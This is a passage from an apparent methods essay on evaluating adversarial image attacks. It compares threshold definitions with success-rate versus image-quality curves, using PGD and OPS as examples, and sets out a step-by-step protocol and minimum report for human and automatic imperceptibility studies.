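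A threshold prevents a strong score on one measure from making up for a serious failure on another. SCOOTER's three-part definition works this way, but all seven attacks failed its imperceptibility condition, so it can't rank them. A threshold also doesn't distinguish a gap of 0.21 from one of 2.7. It suits a claim such as "this attack is imperceptible", but is little help in choosing the best of several imperfect attacks.

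A curve is usually more informative for comparing attack methods. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the pixel limit from 2/255 to 32/255 and plotted success rate against image quality. One attack beats another if its images are better at the same success rate, or if it succeeds more often at the same quality.

Matching the attacks' success rates reversed a common finding. At the usual limit of 16/255, PGD's images seemed better, with an LPIPS of 0.155 compared with 0.293 for the transfer attack OPS. But PGD succeeded only 32% of the time and OPS 96%. When Dai and colleagues lowered the limits of the stronger attacks until they also succeeded 32% of the time, those attacks produced images that scored better than PGD's. PGD had seemed better because a weak attack was being compared with a strong one. Shaar and colleagues'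 study has the same flaw.

The result is limited because the success rates include the surrogate model and the quality metrics are all automatic. If PGD always fooled the surrogate, its average success rate over the seven other models was only about 22%. Dai and colleagues say that human studies are the natural next step.

Unrestricted attacks often have several settings that control their strength, and each can produce a different curve. In Chen and colleagues' 2026 tests, stronger guidance towards a wrong class raised LPIPS by up to 0.060, while doubling the number of queries changed it by at most 0.003. An evaluator should therefore say which setting varied and hold the others fixed. If two attacks' curves cross, neither is better overall, and the choice depends on the success rate an attacker needs.

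Rating five settings of one attack in full SCOOTER studies would cost about £1,075. A cheaper option is to trace the curve with automatic metrics and have people rate two or three points on it, including one where all the attacks have the same success rate. Automatic metrics are probably safer here than for comparing NCF with AdvPP, because the type of change stays the same along the curve.

### An order of measurement

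The following order keeps the human work manageable and makes sure that every rate applies to the same images:

1. Choose photographs that every victim model classifies correctly, and fix the preprocessing. For images made from scratch, generate a control set without the attack.
2. Run each attack at several strengths, save the images and test the saved files. Keep a record of every attempt, including failures.
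3. Use automatic metrics to pick a few settings for human study, with at least one success rate that all the attacks can reach.
4. Draw a random sample of successful images and have people label them, along with their originals or the control images.
5. Have different people judge whether the images with confirmed labels look real, mixed with real photographs from the same source.
6. Calculate the joint count, then compute FID and any full-reference metrics on the same images.

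Labelling comes before the realism study because an image that has changed class can still look perfectly real.

A minimum report would then contain:

- the victim model, the preprocessing, the number of attempts and the number of tries per image
- the number of images that fooled the model, and its error rate on unaltered or control images
- how many successful images people labelled and what share kept their label, with the same share for the originals or control images
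- average realism ratings for adversarial and real images, the gap with its confidence interval, and the equivalence margin
- the joint count as a share of all attempts, with its confidence interval
- results for at least two attack strengths, including one with matched success rates
- FID with its reference set, sample size and score for clean images, plus full-reference metrics where an original exists
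- the images and individual human answers, so that other researchers can apply a different rule
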